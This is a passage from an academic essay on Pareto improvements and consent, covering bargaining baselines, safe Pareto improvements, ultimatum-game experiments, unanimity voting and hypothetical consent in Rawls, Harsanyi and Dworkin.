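This is why Craswell's distinction between two kinds of legal rule matters here. Rules that fix what people have before they bargain also fix the disagreement point (Craswell's "threat point"). The law on whether ranchers must pay when their cattle damage a neighbour's crops is one such rule. Suppose Ann keeps cattle and Ben grows wheat next door. Without a deal, their payoffs, with Ann's first, are (2, 2) if she is liable for the damage and (5, 1) if she isn't. Under either rule, both can gain by agreeing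 to build a fence, and the Nash solution gives (6, 6) if she is liable and (8, 4) if she isn't. If a legislature ended Ann's liability, Ben would lose 2, and nobody would have to compensate him to get his agreement to the change.

A rule about the terms of a deal works differently. Suppose the law adds a guarantee to every fencing contract that lowers Ann's utility by 1 and raises Ben's by 2, and suppose they can transfer utility through the price. Ann can charge more, like the builder who faced specific performance. They now have 13 to share instead of 12, so the Nash solution starting from (2, 2) is (6.5, 6.5), and both gain from the rule.

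For the same reason, a court will find it hard to change how people divide their gains by changing the terms of their contracts. Craswell gives the example of a product with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $100,000 accident. A seller who must pay for such accidents will add about $100 to the price. A court might think this division unfair to sellers and deduct $100 from every award of damages, but sellers and buyers who knew about the deduction would adjust the price to account for it. What each side brings to the bargain has a more lasting effect on the division. Craswell puts the rules against fraud and duress in this category, although they belong to contract law, because they limit what people can fall back on when they reach no voluntary agreement.

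Some rules about contracts also leave people with uncompensated losses. Craswell imagines that one remedy for broken contracts suits 80 percent of pairs of buyers and sellers, while a different remedy suits the other 20 percent. Whichever remedy the law makes the default, the pairs that want the other must pay to negotiate for it, and like the factory's neighbours, they have no contract with those who benefit. Each default rule is Pareto optimal, and neither is a Pareto improvement over the other. Craswell points out that if all the buyers and sellers were to bargain over the rule together, it is not at all clear what the disagreement point would be. That is a serious gap, because the theory of division that Coleman tentatively accepts depends heavily on the disagreement point.

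### Buchanan and Gauthier

Someone therefore has to decide which starting point counts. The economist James Buchanan and the philosopher David Gauthier both wanted to base social rules on agreements that benefit everyone, but they gave opposite answers.

According to an essay in Liberty Matters (2013), an online discussion forum, a reformer of Buchanan's kind starts from the status quo, the "here and now", and treats each proposal as a hypothesis that fails if people do not agree to it. Those who would lose must therefore actually receive compensation, even if the status quo is biased in their favour. Another essay in Liberty Matters (2013) describes agreement in Buchanan's theory as a way of getting from here to there, "wherever 'here' may be".

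This is much more demanding than the Kaldor–Hicks test, because it requires people's actual agreement. But it also protects whatever people happen to have. Suppose Ann and Ben were at (2, 2) until Ann seized Ben's well, which moved them to (5, 1). Giving it back would drop her from 5 to 2, so it would not be a Pareto improvement over the status quo, and she can refuse unless Ben pays her. Critics have pointed out that, on Buchanan's view, abolishing slavery would have required the slaveowners' consent. When the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it granted slaveowners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

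Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, rejects both Buchanan's starting point and the threat point, which the economist John Harsanyi had used. He argues that the starting point for a bargain must exclude whatever people have gained by making others worse off. He calls this condition the "proviso" and derives it from Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that people who take land for themselves must leave "enough, and as good" for others. In the example, Ann's gains from the well don't count, so she and Ben bargain from (2, 2) and settle at (6, 6) instead of (8, 4).

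Gauthier's case for the proviso rests partly on whether people would keep their agreements. If some masters offer to free their slaves on condition that the slaves go on serving them voluntarily, both sides seem to gain, since the masters no longer have to pay for guards and the slaves are no longer whipped. But once the guards have gone, the former slaves have little reason to go on serving. Ben is in a similar position. If he accepts (8, 4) only because Ann's men are guarding the well, and she sends them away as part of the deal, his fallback improves and he has good reason to renegotiate.

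This objection is strong against agreements that remove the threat behind them, but weaker when the threat remains. If Ann keeps her men at the well, Ben may have every reason to stick to (8, 4). Arneson makes a more general version of this point in *Rational Contractarianism, Corrective Justice, and Tort Law*. In any realistic world, even equally rational people have unequal resources and unequal opportunities to prey on others. Arneson argues that no constraints that would be rational for all of them to accept could treat them symmetrically. Where people also differ in how rational they are, it would be in a person's interest to deal fairly with those who are clever and tough enough to reciprocate, and to exploit everyone else.

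A defender of Gauthier might reply that strong people should be cautious, because the weak may have powerful allies or become strong themselves. Arneson answers that people often know quite well how strong they are, and that uncertainty does not always make caution rational. If that is right, the proviso has to rest on a moral judgement that Ann shouldn't profit from taking the well, and she may not share that judgement.

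Buchanan's approach avoids that judgement, but it lets people bargain with whatever they have taken. Even on this approach, the status quo does not get its authority from everyone's consent. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan concedes that his contractual account of society up to that point applies only to a community whose members live forever. People born later never agreed to the arrangements they inherit. Other theorists use a hypothetical baseline, such as a lottery in which one randomly chosen person decides everything, but they must then explain why anyone should accept it as the starting point.

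### Safe Pareto improvements

So far we have assumed that Ann and Ben know what will happen if they don't agree. In practice, people often disagree about this too. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the problem with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. They could agree to toss a coin to decide who dares, which would give each an average of 3. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 without a deal and will turn down the coin toss. No outcome could give both players 5, because their payoffs never add up to more than 6. A player might also pretend to expect 5 in order to get better terms.

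A safe Pareto improvement is a way around this. It changes how people play a game so that everyone does at least as well as they would have done by default, whatever that would have been. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea for people who leave a decision to representatives, either human negotiators or computer programs. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil, and each parliament appoints a commission to decide what to do. If both countries send armies to claim the desert, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

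The parliaments don't know what their commissions will do, but they can change the instructions. They tell the commissions to leave the armies at home and to make any claims through the countries' leaders. The commissions must also treat a clash between two such claims as worth −3, like a war, although a clash without armies is worth 1 to each country. The commissions now face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should make the same decisions. If they would have gone to war, each country gets 1 instead of −3, and in every other case the countries get what they would have got anyway. Each parliament makes its instructions conditional on the other's doing the same, since an unarmed country would otherwise be easy to invade.

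The guarantee assumes that the representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Neither assumption requires the parliaments to predict the outcome. This solves the problem of an unknown baseline, but it does not make the baseline fairer. If Aliceland's commission would have got the whole desert because it was more reckless, Aliceland still gets the whole desert. Gauthier would presumably object to that for the same reason he objects to bargaining from the status quo.

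Later work removes the need for representatives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, describe two countries in a dispute over a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each expects a payoff close to 5 by sending its navy while the other backs down, but no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. They can agree to play a "token game" instead of agreeing on an outcome. Each writes down a move, and they reveal their moves at the same time. The moves have no effect in themselves, but the countries have already promised which real actions they will take for each combination. A country that would have won 5 still gets 5, while its rival gets 2 instead of 0.

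The 2026 paper adds payments between the players. In one version of Chicken, the second player has an extra action, Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never choose Concede by default, because swerving is always better, but the players can use it in a token game. When the first player's token is "dare" and the second's is "swerve", the second player actually concedes and the first pays back 3. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of the usual 5 and 1. With similar promises for the other combinations, a player who would have got v by default gets 0.5v + 2.5, which is never less than v in this game.

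The players also have other safe improvements available. They could arrange their promises so that the first player always gets 2 more than by default and the second gets the default payoff. They could also do the reverse, or give each player 1 more. They can adopt only one of these arrangements. They no longer need to agree about what would have happened without a deal, but they still have to agree on how to divide a gain of 2.

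Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, where SPI stands for safe Pareto improvement. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia could also use a set of instructions under which a clash of claims ends with Aliceland peacefully annexing the desert. Aliceland prefers these instructions, but Bobbesia prefers the original ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can still benefit by accepting whatever safe improvement the other side demands, as long as it can't be safely improved further. That would often be better than a war, but a country known to do this lets its rival choose the division, so it may not want to.

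DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution for computer programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for the people they work for. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage for when the first choices clash. Each assistant then announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set can depend on the other assistant's code. If the sets overlap, the assistants choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal within the overlap.

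Under certain assumptions, each person does at least as well as in their worst Pareto optimal outcome. The most important assumption is that people are sure their counterparts won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each person 1 instead of 0, but it doesn't settle who gets 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that programs may fail to do any better than the guarantee. The guarantee wouldn't help Ann and Ben if they can reach any point on their line from (2, 10) to (10, 2), because the worst Pareto optimal outcome for each of them is then 2, which they already have at S.

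Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often players could disagree about safe Pareto improvements in 350,000 randomly generated two-player games. Such an improvement existed in 46 percent of the games when players could use token games and payments, and in 7.5 percent when they could only agree on a single outcome. But in 33 percent of all games, only one player could gain, so the other had no reason of their own to agree. Both could gain in the rest of the 46 percent, with the same favourite improvement in 5 percent of all games and different favourites in 8 percent.

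When the players had different favourites, adopting one player's favourite gave the other an average of only 9 percent of the most they could have gained. At the Nash solution, players got an average of 62 percent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions gave very similar figures. These are averages over both players, so they could hide a rule that favours one player at the other's expense. The method from the Aliceland example caused much less conflict when it did not include payments. The players had different favourites in only 0.2 percent of games, although a safe improvement existed in only 6 percent. Payments create many more opportunities for mutual gain, but they also let players shift gains from one to the other, which gives them more to disagree about.

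These calculations assume that both players know how much each improvement is worth to the other. But an improvement's value to a player depends on what that player privately expects to happen by default, and they may have reasons to lie about that. A player who stands to get 9 percent of their possible gain may also refuse in the hope of a better offer, even though they would do better by accepting than by playing the original game, just as Ben would do better under A than under S.

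## Why people refuse offers that would benefit them

People turn down offers as lopsided as (9.9, 2.1), even when they have no chance of a better one. They also refuse for tactical reasons, or because they misjudge what the other side would pay. These refusals can look alike, but they call for different responses. A fairer split may win over someone who feels insulted, but it may encourage someone who is bluffing to ask for more.

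### The ultimatum game

Economists study refusals with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. They split it that way if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if she refuses. The players are usually anonymous and play once, so refusing can't win her a better offer. Measured in money, any split that gives both players something is a strict Pareto improvement over both getting nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept one dollar out of a hundred.

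Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first ultimatum game experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982). Their 21 pairs of players divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, seven proposers offered half, and the average offer was 37 percent. A week later, with experienced players, the average fell to 32 percent, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

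Hundreds of later experiments found much the same. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4 percent on average, and responders refused 16.2 percent of offers. That refusal rate understates how readily people refuse low offers, because most proposers don't risk making them. Students turn down offers of 20 percent about half the time.

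In some versions, responders state in advance the lowest offer they would accept. This is an acceptance threshold, the lowest utility at which a person consents to an option. It can be well above what she gets if she refuses. Ben has 2 at the status quo, S, but if his threshold were 5, he would turn down both A and D.

The smallest offer people will accept varies a great deal between societies. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports results from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. It was played in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, usually for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from 26 to 58 percent of the sum. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30 percent or less. The Hadza of Tanzania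 refused 24 percent of all offers and 43 percent of those at or below 20 percent. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders refused offers above half almost as often as offers below it. Dislike of getting the smaller share can't explain why they refused more than half, but a large gift from a stranger may create a debt that the recipient doesn't want.

How the players got the money also matters. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, describe experiments in which people bid for the two roles. The proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's, and the players then rarely split the money equally. Responders typically got around a third. The even split in the standard game therefore seems to depend partly on the money being a windfall to which neither player has a better claim.

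Fairness seems to matter less when refusing an offer costs more money. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* tested sums in Indonesia of up to three times what the average participant spent in a month. As the sums rose, responders became more willing to accept a given percentage, though proposers hardly changed their offers. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) varied the stakes by a factor of 1,000 in Indian villages and nudged proposers towards low offers. According to a summary of the experiment, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), responders refused more than a quarter of offers at the second-largest sum, about a month's income, but only 1 in 24 at the largest, about a year's income.

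Most people will give up some money to turn down an unfair offer, but few will give up a large part of a year's income. Inferring consent from a small benefit is therefore risky, as when an official assumes that all commuters would agree to a plan because it saves each of them two minutes a day. The inference is safer when the benefit is very large, at least as a prediction of what people would say.

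### The division or the proposer?

A responder who refuses 20 percent may dislike the division itself, or she may resent the person who proposed it. Researchers try to separate these motives by having a computer make some of the offers. Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, found that people accepted unequal offers more often when a computer had generated them at random. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Money talks*, showed 28 people offers that supposedly came from either earlier participants or a computer. When offered 20 percent, they refused 60 percent of the time if they thought the offer came from a person and 34 percent of the time if they thought it came from a computer.

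Unlike refusing a person's offer, refusing a computer's takes no money from anybody, so we can't simply attribute the 26-point difference to resentment of the proposer and the other 34 points to dislike of the division. *There's Something about a Fair Split* describes a version in which a computer sometimes chose the split instead of the human proposer. Responders refused 8:2 splits 33.2 percent of the time when the proposer had chosen them and 30.5 percent when the computer had, a much smaller difference.

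The other options open to the proposer mattered far more. Responders refused the 8:2 split 47.3 percent of the time when the alternative was an even split, but only 18.6 percent of the time when the alternative would have given them even less. In both cases, accepting gave them the same gain over getting nothing. Only the alternative offer changed, and a Pareto comparison with the status quo leaves that out.

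People also care about how their refusal affects the proposer. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) compares the ultimatum game with an "impunity game", in which the proposer keeps his share even if the responder refuses hers. The proposers didn't know which game they were playing, so they couldn't adjust their offers to it. Responders refused 33.3 percent of 80:20 offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5 percent in the impunity game, although they reported more anger in the impunity game. If they had refused simply because they were angry, we would expect more refusals in the impunity game. They seem to have refused mainly to punish the proposer or to make the outcome more equal.

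This doesn't explain why anyone refuses money from a computer, and Buskens and colleagues note that some earlier studies found similar refusal rates in the two games. On balance, people seem to object to both the division and the proposer's conduct, but they are much more likely to refuse when doing so changes what the proposer gets.

### Holding out for more

Outside the laboratory, a refusal is often followed by another offer. Suppose Ann proposes A, which would give Ben 3. If he refuses, there is some chance, p, that she will agree to C, which would give him 6. Otherwise they stay at S, where he has 2. Refusing is then worth

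6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p

to him, which is more than 3 whenever p is above one in four. Ben may have no complaint about A's fairness and no wish to punish Ann. He refuses because he thinks he can probably do better.

Ann can reason the same way. Suppose each thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the other will eventually give way completely. If Ben gives way, the outcome is A, and if Ann does, it is B. Holding out is then worth 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25 to each, so both would turn down C, which gives them only 6. As in the game of Chicken, their expectations are incompatible, and they may stay at S for a long time while each waits for the other to give in.

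### When neither side knows what the other would accept

A deal can also fail even when neither side is stubborn or overconfident. Suppose a woman has a piano that is worth 400 to her and 600 to a possible buyer. Any price between those figures would benefit both. Each knows only what the piano is worth to them, and thinks its worth to the other is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000.

If the seller can name one final price, P, her expected gain is

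(P − 400) × (1,000 − P)/1,000

because she gains P − 400 if she sells, and the fraction is the chance that the buyer values the piano at P or more. Her best price is 700, which gives her an expected gain of 90. A price of 500 would give her only 50. She asks for 700, and the buyer walks away. If the buyer makes the final offer instead, the same kind of calculation leads him to offer 300, and the seller refuses. Nor does it necessarily help if he suggests 500 at the start, because that tells her the piano is worth at least 500 to him and gives her a reason to ask for more.

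A cleverer procedure might seem to be the answer, such as sealed bids or a trusted mediator. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can solve the problem completely. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller whose values are private, independent of each other and drawn from continuous ranges that overlap. No trading procedure can then meet all four of these conditions:

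- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each person does best by being honest about their value if the other is honest too.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part, whatever their own value is.
- The procedure needs no money from outside.

The difficulty comes from requiring that neither person gain by lying. One procedure that meets this requirement charges the buyer the seller's stated value, 400, and pays the seller the buyer's stated value, 600. It works because each person's statement affects only whether they trade, not how much that person pays or receives. But somebody else has to supply the 200 difference, which is the entire gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that every procedure meeting the first three conditions runs short of money on average.

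In this example, under the procedure that achieves the largest expected gains without a subsidy, the piano sells only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 250. The actual difference is 200, so even this procedure doesn't produce a sale. It prevents about 44 percent of worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only 16 percent of the possible gains.

The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows that a trade is worthwhile. If the buyer's value is certainly above 500 and the seller's is certainly below it, they will always trade at a fixed price of 500. An official who knew both values could also order a sale at 500 and make both people better off. But people have reason to hide their values, and neither of them would have agreed to the sale.

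### The value of being able to say no

Someone may also refuse an offer because she would lose bargaining power by accepting it. Suppose a station operator needs wheelchair users' agreement to reopen a disused platform that they can't reach. Reopening it would help other passengers and would seem to leave wheelchair users no worse off, since they can't use the platform either way. But if they agree without getting a lift in return, they will have nothing left to offer for one later, and the operator may learn that it can ignore them next time.

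If wheelchair users have a chance of getting a lift by refusing to let the platform reopen without one, the reopening isn't a Pareto improvement, because it takes away a power that was worth something to them. Suppose a lift is worth 10 to them, and refusing gives them a 30 percent chance of getting one. The closed platform is then worth 3 to them, and they would lose that if it opened without a lift.

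One reply is that this changes the standard meaning of "improvement". A Pareto comparison is between two options, here an open platform without a lift and a closed one. Wheelchair users object that the plan is worse for them than a third option, reopening the platform with a lift. If a change had to be at least as good for everyone as every deal they might have got instead, hardly anything would count as an improvement. On the standard meaning, opening the platform without a lift is an improvement over leaving it closed for good, but wheelchair users may still reasonably refuse it.

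The problem with this reply is that, in judging how well off someone is, we already count other things, such as money, that are useful only for what they can bring later. A woman who gives away her savings is worse off even if she had no plans to spend them, and a veto can be an asset in much the same way.

The disagreement is partly about what to count in the value of the status quo. Ben's 2 is what he gets if S lasts indefinitely. If S also gives him an even chance of reaching C, it is worth 4 to him, and moving to A would make him worse off. Either number is legitimate, but if we use 2 to show that A is an improvement, we can't ignore the extra 2 when explaining why he refuses. The lost leverage is often small. Someone who sells one of a thousand similar houses gives up very little power over the buyer, and a small payment would make up for it.

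### Unanimity as the test

We can also use consent to find out which changes are improvements. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass it only with unanimous or nearly unanimous support. If a project is worth more than it costs, some way of sharing the cost would leave everyone better off, so everyone could vote for it. If legislators try many ways of sharing the cost and none wins enough support, the project probably isn't worth the money.

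In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock took unanimity as their standard because it is the only voting rule under which nobody can impose a loss on anyone else. They did not recommend it for every decision, because getting everyone to agree takes time and effort.

Suppose 100 villagers are considering a bridge that costs 600 and is worth 10 to each of them. If they share the cost equally, everyone pays 6 and gains 4. Under a unanimity rule, one villager can refuse to vote for the bridge unless he pays nothing. The others could agree, pay about 6.06 each, and still benefit. But everyone else can make the same demand. If 41 villagers do, the other 59 would have to pay about 10.17 each, which is more than the bridge is worth to them. The bridge then isn't built, even though sharing the cost equally would have made everyone better off.

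Buchanan and Tullock described the choice of a voting rule as a balance between two costs that depend on k, the number of people who must agree to a decision. The cost a person can expect from decisions made against her wishes, E(k), falls as k rises and reaches zero when everyone must agree. The cost of reaching a decision, D(k), rises with k, and rises steeply near unanimity because each of the last few voters knows that the deal depends on her. The best rule minimises E(k) + D(k), and there is no general reason for it to be a bare majority. People may want a higher threshold for decisions that could take their homes than for decisions about the colour of the buses.

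They reserved unanimity for choosing the voting rule itself. People who don't know which side they will be on in future votes might all accept a rule under which they sometimes lose. Someone who has accepted it has consented to her losses in roughly the way Posner's lottery player has. But this consent doesn't extend to anyone born after the rule was chosen.

A unanimous vote is good evidence that a change is an improvement, as Coleman said of informed agreement in general. A failed vote is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because some people who wanted the change may have voted no in the hope of getting a better deal.

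### If it helps everyone, why has nobody done it?

In *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), Calabresi doubted that any Pareto improvements remain for lawyers and economists to find. If a change would hurt nobody, nobody would object, so people would already have made it. Anyone who does object must believe, rightly or wrongly, that she will lose something.

Calabresi argues that a society is always at a Pareto optimal point, or about to reach one. His argument depends on a very broad meaning of "worse off", which counts moral disapproval, envy and the loss of a bargaining chip as losses, along with losses of money and health. He also holds that transaction costs, such as the effort of negotiating or finding out what is possible, limit which changes are available, just as technology does. Anyone who wants to change things must therefore either make somebody worse off or discover something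 new that makes better arrangements possible.

On Calabresi's definition, people accept every Pareto improvement that is really available to them. The inference from benefit to consent then holds, but only because a plan that somebody rejects doesn't count as a Pareto improvement. Calabresi says that calling it one while forcing that person to go along would rob the concept "of all its force". As with utilities that include every possible objection, an official can't learn anything new from the inference.

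Calabresi's argument also changes the baseline. When Ben turns down A in the hope of C, he believes that A is worse than what he can get by waiting, not that it is worse than staying at S for good. Accepting A is a loss only if we measure from his expectations, and Ann's expectations may be incompatible with his. Describing their deadlock as a transaction cost makes S Pareto optimal by definition, but both would still prefer four other options to S. It seems more useful to say that they have failed to agree on an improvement than to say that none exists.

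### Principles and tactics

Suppose three of the villagers vote against the bridge. One objects because the road to it would cross her mother's grave. Another objects because the mill owner, who would gain far more than she would, would pay the same 6. The third likes the plan but wants to pay nothing.

Many people would give the third villager's vote less weight than the two women's. He has no complaint about the bridge, and if everyone acted as he does, it would not be built. If overruled, he loses only the chance to gain at his neighbours' expense. Governments often reason this way when they force the last few landowners on a railway's route to sell at the market price. More money may not answer the objection of the woman with the grave, but the village could satisfy the woman who resents the mill owner's share by charging the mill owner more.

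The opposing view is that people don't need a good reason to refuse. The village wants the third man's money, and he is no more obliged to explain himself than a shopper who leaves a shop without buying anything. Calabresi adds that we may well be right to discount an unworthy objection, but that we are then relying on a value that not everyone shares rather than on the Pareto test. Motives are also hard to verify. If the village exempts people with graves to protect and charges everyone else, many people will falsely claim to have graves. And the woman who wants the mill owner to pay more may be able to get a fair share only by holding out, in which case her refusal is both principled and tactical.

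Overriding a refusal seems easier to justify when the person refuses only to get a better price. If the village builds the bridge despite the third man's refusal and charges him 6, he will be 4 better off. The others can defend this by pointing to the bridge's benefits and the unfairness of letting him pay nothing, but not by saying that he agreed.

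## Whether people would consent under ideal conditions

The villagers who overrule the third man might still say, as people often do in such cases, that he would have agreed to the bridge if he had been reasonable. Ignorance, stubbornness and greed lead people to refuse good offers, so perhaps what matters is what they would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. But nobody can ask the ideal version of a neighbour. Someone else has to work out the answer, and its value depends on the evidence they use.

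If the villagers' only evidence is that the bridge would leave the man 4 better off, saying that he would consent adds nothing to saying that he would gain. Coleman made this objection to Posner, and it persuaded Craswell to assess the efficiency of legal rules directly, without adding that people would have agreed to them. Craswell points out that any fault in the argument from benefit is also a fault in the argument from consent. If a court measures benefit by what people would pay, the rich count for more, and they still count for more if the court calls the result hypothetical consent.

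In Craswell's view, economists who write about what rational parties would choose are mostly using a shorthand, like those who refer to the rule an all-knowing planner would adopt. They work out which rule is efficient and then attribute it to the planner, rather than imagining a planner to find out what he would do.

To learn more, the villagers need evidence about the man himself. He may have paid his share of last year's well without complaint, or he may have said for years that he wants no road to the next valley. Whatever he stands to gain, such evidence can count for or against the claim that he would consent.

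### Two unconscious patients

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, states the problem in general terms. Suppose an action is permissible because a person would consent to it, and she would consent for certain reasons. Then those reasons make the action permissible, and her consent seems to add nothing to the justification. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument but doubts that it always succeeds.

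Suppose two unconscious patients need a blood transfusion and would benefit equally from surviving. One would agree to it if she were awake. The other is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions. Neither has told the doctors anything, yet the doctors seem to have at least some reason to treat the two differently. The doctors don't need to know whether the first patient would agree because she fears death, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. So her hypothetical consent may matter in its own right, just as actual consent matters whatever a person's reasons for giving it.

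This defence works because the answer depends on the patient's own commitments. Enoch thinks it is weaker when we ask what she would accept if she were rational, at least if being rational means responding to good reasons. We then have to work out what there is good reason to accept in order to know what she would accept, so her consent is redundant again. The same worry applies to part of the idea of extrapolated volition, on which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, because the more we idealise people, the less we learn about them from what they would want.

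Even the first patient's hypothetical consent does only part of what actual consent does. Enoch distinguishes two things we might want from consent: that what happens to a person fits her deepest commitments, and that she gets to decide. Hypothetical consent can help with the first but not the second.

### Whose consent?

In Craswell's example, 80 percent of the pairs of buyers and sellers want specific performance as the default remedy, and the rest want money damages. All of them are already rational and well informed, so idealising them further would not change their preferences, and no default is one that every pair would have chosen. If the law makes specific performance the default and calls it the rule the parties would have agreed to, that description is false for 20 percent of the pairs.

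The most efficient default may not even be the one most pairs would have chosen. Suppose 80 of every 100 pairs want specific performance and 20 want money damages, and that a clause for specific performance costs 10 to write while one for money damages costs 50. If specific performance is the default, 20 pairs pay 50 each, for a total of 1,000. If money damages are the default, 80 pairs pay 10 each, for a total of 800. An economist who wants to keep costs down would choose money damages, even though most pairs want specific performance.

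One could try to restore unanimity by leaving some people out. Craswell imagines plots of land that differ in how easily they erode. Sellers know which plots are risky, but buyers can't tell. If sellers had to pay for erosion damage, risky plots would cost more, and people who wanted to build would tend to buy safe ones. Buyers and the owners of safe plots might well agree to this rule. The owners of risky plots would not, because they probably couldn't sell their land. We can still say that everyone who ought to be trading would agree, but we would be using efficiency to decide who ought to be trading.

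Coleman suggests that people might agree to a method instead of a rule, such as letting the courts pick whichever rule is most efficient. This could win the consent of people who don't know which rule that is, but not of the owners of risky land, who can see that they would lose. Craswell thinks these owners would agree only if the others paid them, or if everyone had to negotiate without knowing which kind of land they owned.

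### Contracts that nobody made

Negotiation of the second kind is the central idea of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which the philosopher John Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice from an "original position". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the choosers as rational agents or trustees who want the best for the people they represent, but don't know morally irrelevant facts about them. Rawls calls this lack of knowledge a veil of ignorance.

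The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), grants for the sake of argument that these people would choose Rawls's principles, and asks why that should matter to anyone else. He argues that an actual contract gives us a reason to hold people to its terms, even if they misjudged their interests when they signed it, but that a hypothetical contract does not, because it "is no contract at all".

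Suppose a man would sell a painting for $100 on Monday because he doesn't know it is valuable, and on Tuesday he learns what it is worth. A court shouldn't force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. Someone with a bet on an outsider might gladly sell her ticket before the race for twice what she paid, but it would be unfair to take it from her at that price when the horse is about to win. A choice can be in a person's interest while she is ignorant and against it once she knows more. People behind a veil of ignorance know much less than the people who have to live by their choice.

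Hypothetical agreement can still draw attention to a good reason. In another of Dworkin's examples, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One proposes abandoning the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. It makes sense to tell him that he would have agreed to this beforehand, but the point of saying so is that the proposal is fair and that only someone with an immediate interest in rejecting it could disagree. If he can show that it isn't fair, he doesn't also have to answer the claim that he would have agreed to it.

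The third villager is like this player. Before he knew that he could hold out for a free bridge, he would probably have thought it fair to share the cost. But a veil can hide good objections as well as bad ones. Behind it, the woman who doesn't want a road across her mother's grave would know only that she had a 1 in 100 chance of having that objection, and she might vote for the road.

Sometimes hypothetical agreement doesn't point to any reason. Dworkin's player might have agreed to the rule beforehand only because the other player insisted on it and he badly wanted a game. He can admit this and say he is lucky nobody raised the matter. Similarly, Ben might have accepted A if Ann had made it her final offer. If she never did, the fact that he would have given in is no argument for A now.

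Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends a larger role for hypothetical consent. Dworkin's objection concerns enforcement, and Stark accepts that someone who weeds a garden without asking can't collect $25 from the owner just because she would have agreed to pay. But most moral rules, such as the rule against injuring people, don't get their authority from actual consent. Stark argues that hypothetical consent can show both that we have reason to follow a moral rule and that a political principle is legitimate, without showing that anyone may force us to comply.

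On one reading of such theories, ideal people would choose certain principles because those principles are just, which makes the choice redundant. Stark prefers the reading on which principles are just because they result from a fair way of choosing. This avoids the redundancy, but the principles then depend heavily on how we set up the choice, because different versions of the veil of ignorance give different answers.

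### Behind the veil

Suppose Ann and Ben must choose an option without knowing which of them will be Ann and which will be Ben. They are in the same position, so they have nothing to bargain about, and whatever is rational for one is rational for the other. They will agree, provided that exactly one choice is rational.

John Harsanyi assumed that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. She should then pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of Ann's and Ben's utilities. Rawls thought the parties would choose the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible. He applied it to a society's basic institutions and measured people's positions by "primary goods" such as income and opportunities, but in this example it amounts to making the lower of the two numbers as high as possible.

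| Option | Ann | Ben | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 11 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Rawls's parties choose C, while Harsanyi's chooser, though completely impartial, is indifferent between A, B, C and E. If E gave Ann 12 instead of 11, its average would be 6.5 and Harsanyi's chooser would pick it, although Ben would have less than he has at S. Rawls's parties can also make someone worse off. If Ann and Ben were already at E, moving to C would leave Ann with 5 less. Impartial people may therefore choose something that isn't a Pareto improvement over the status quo, and they turn down several options that are.

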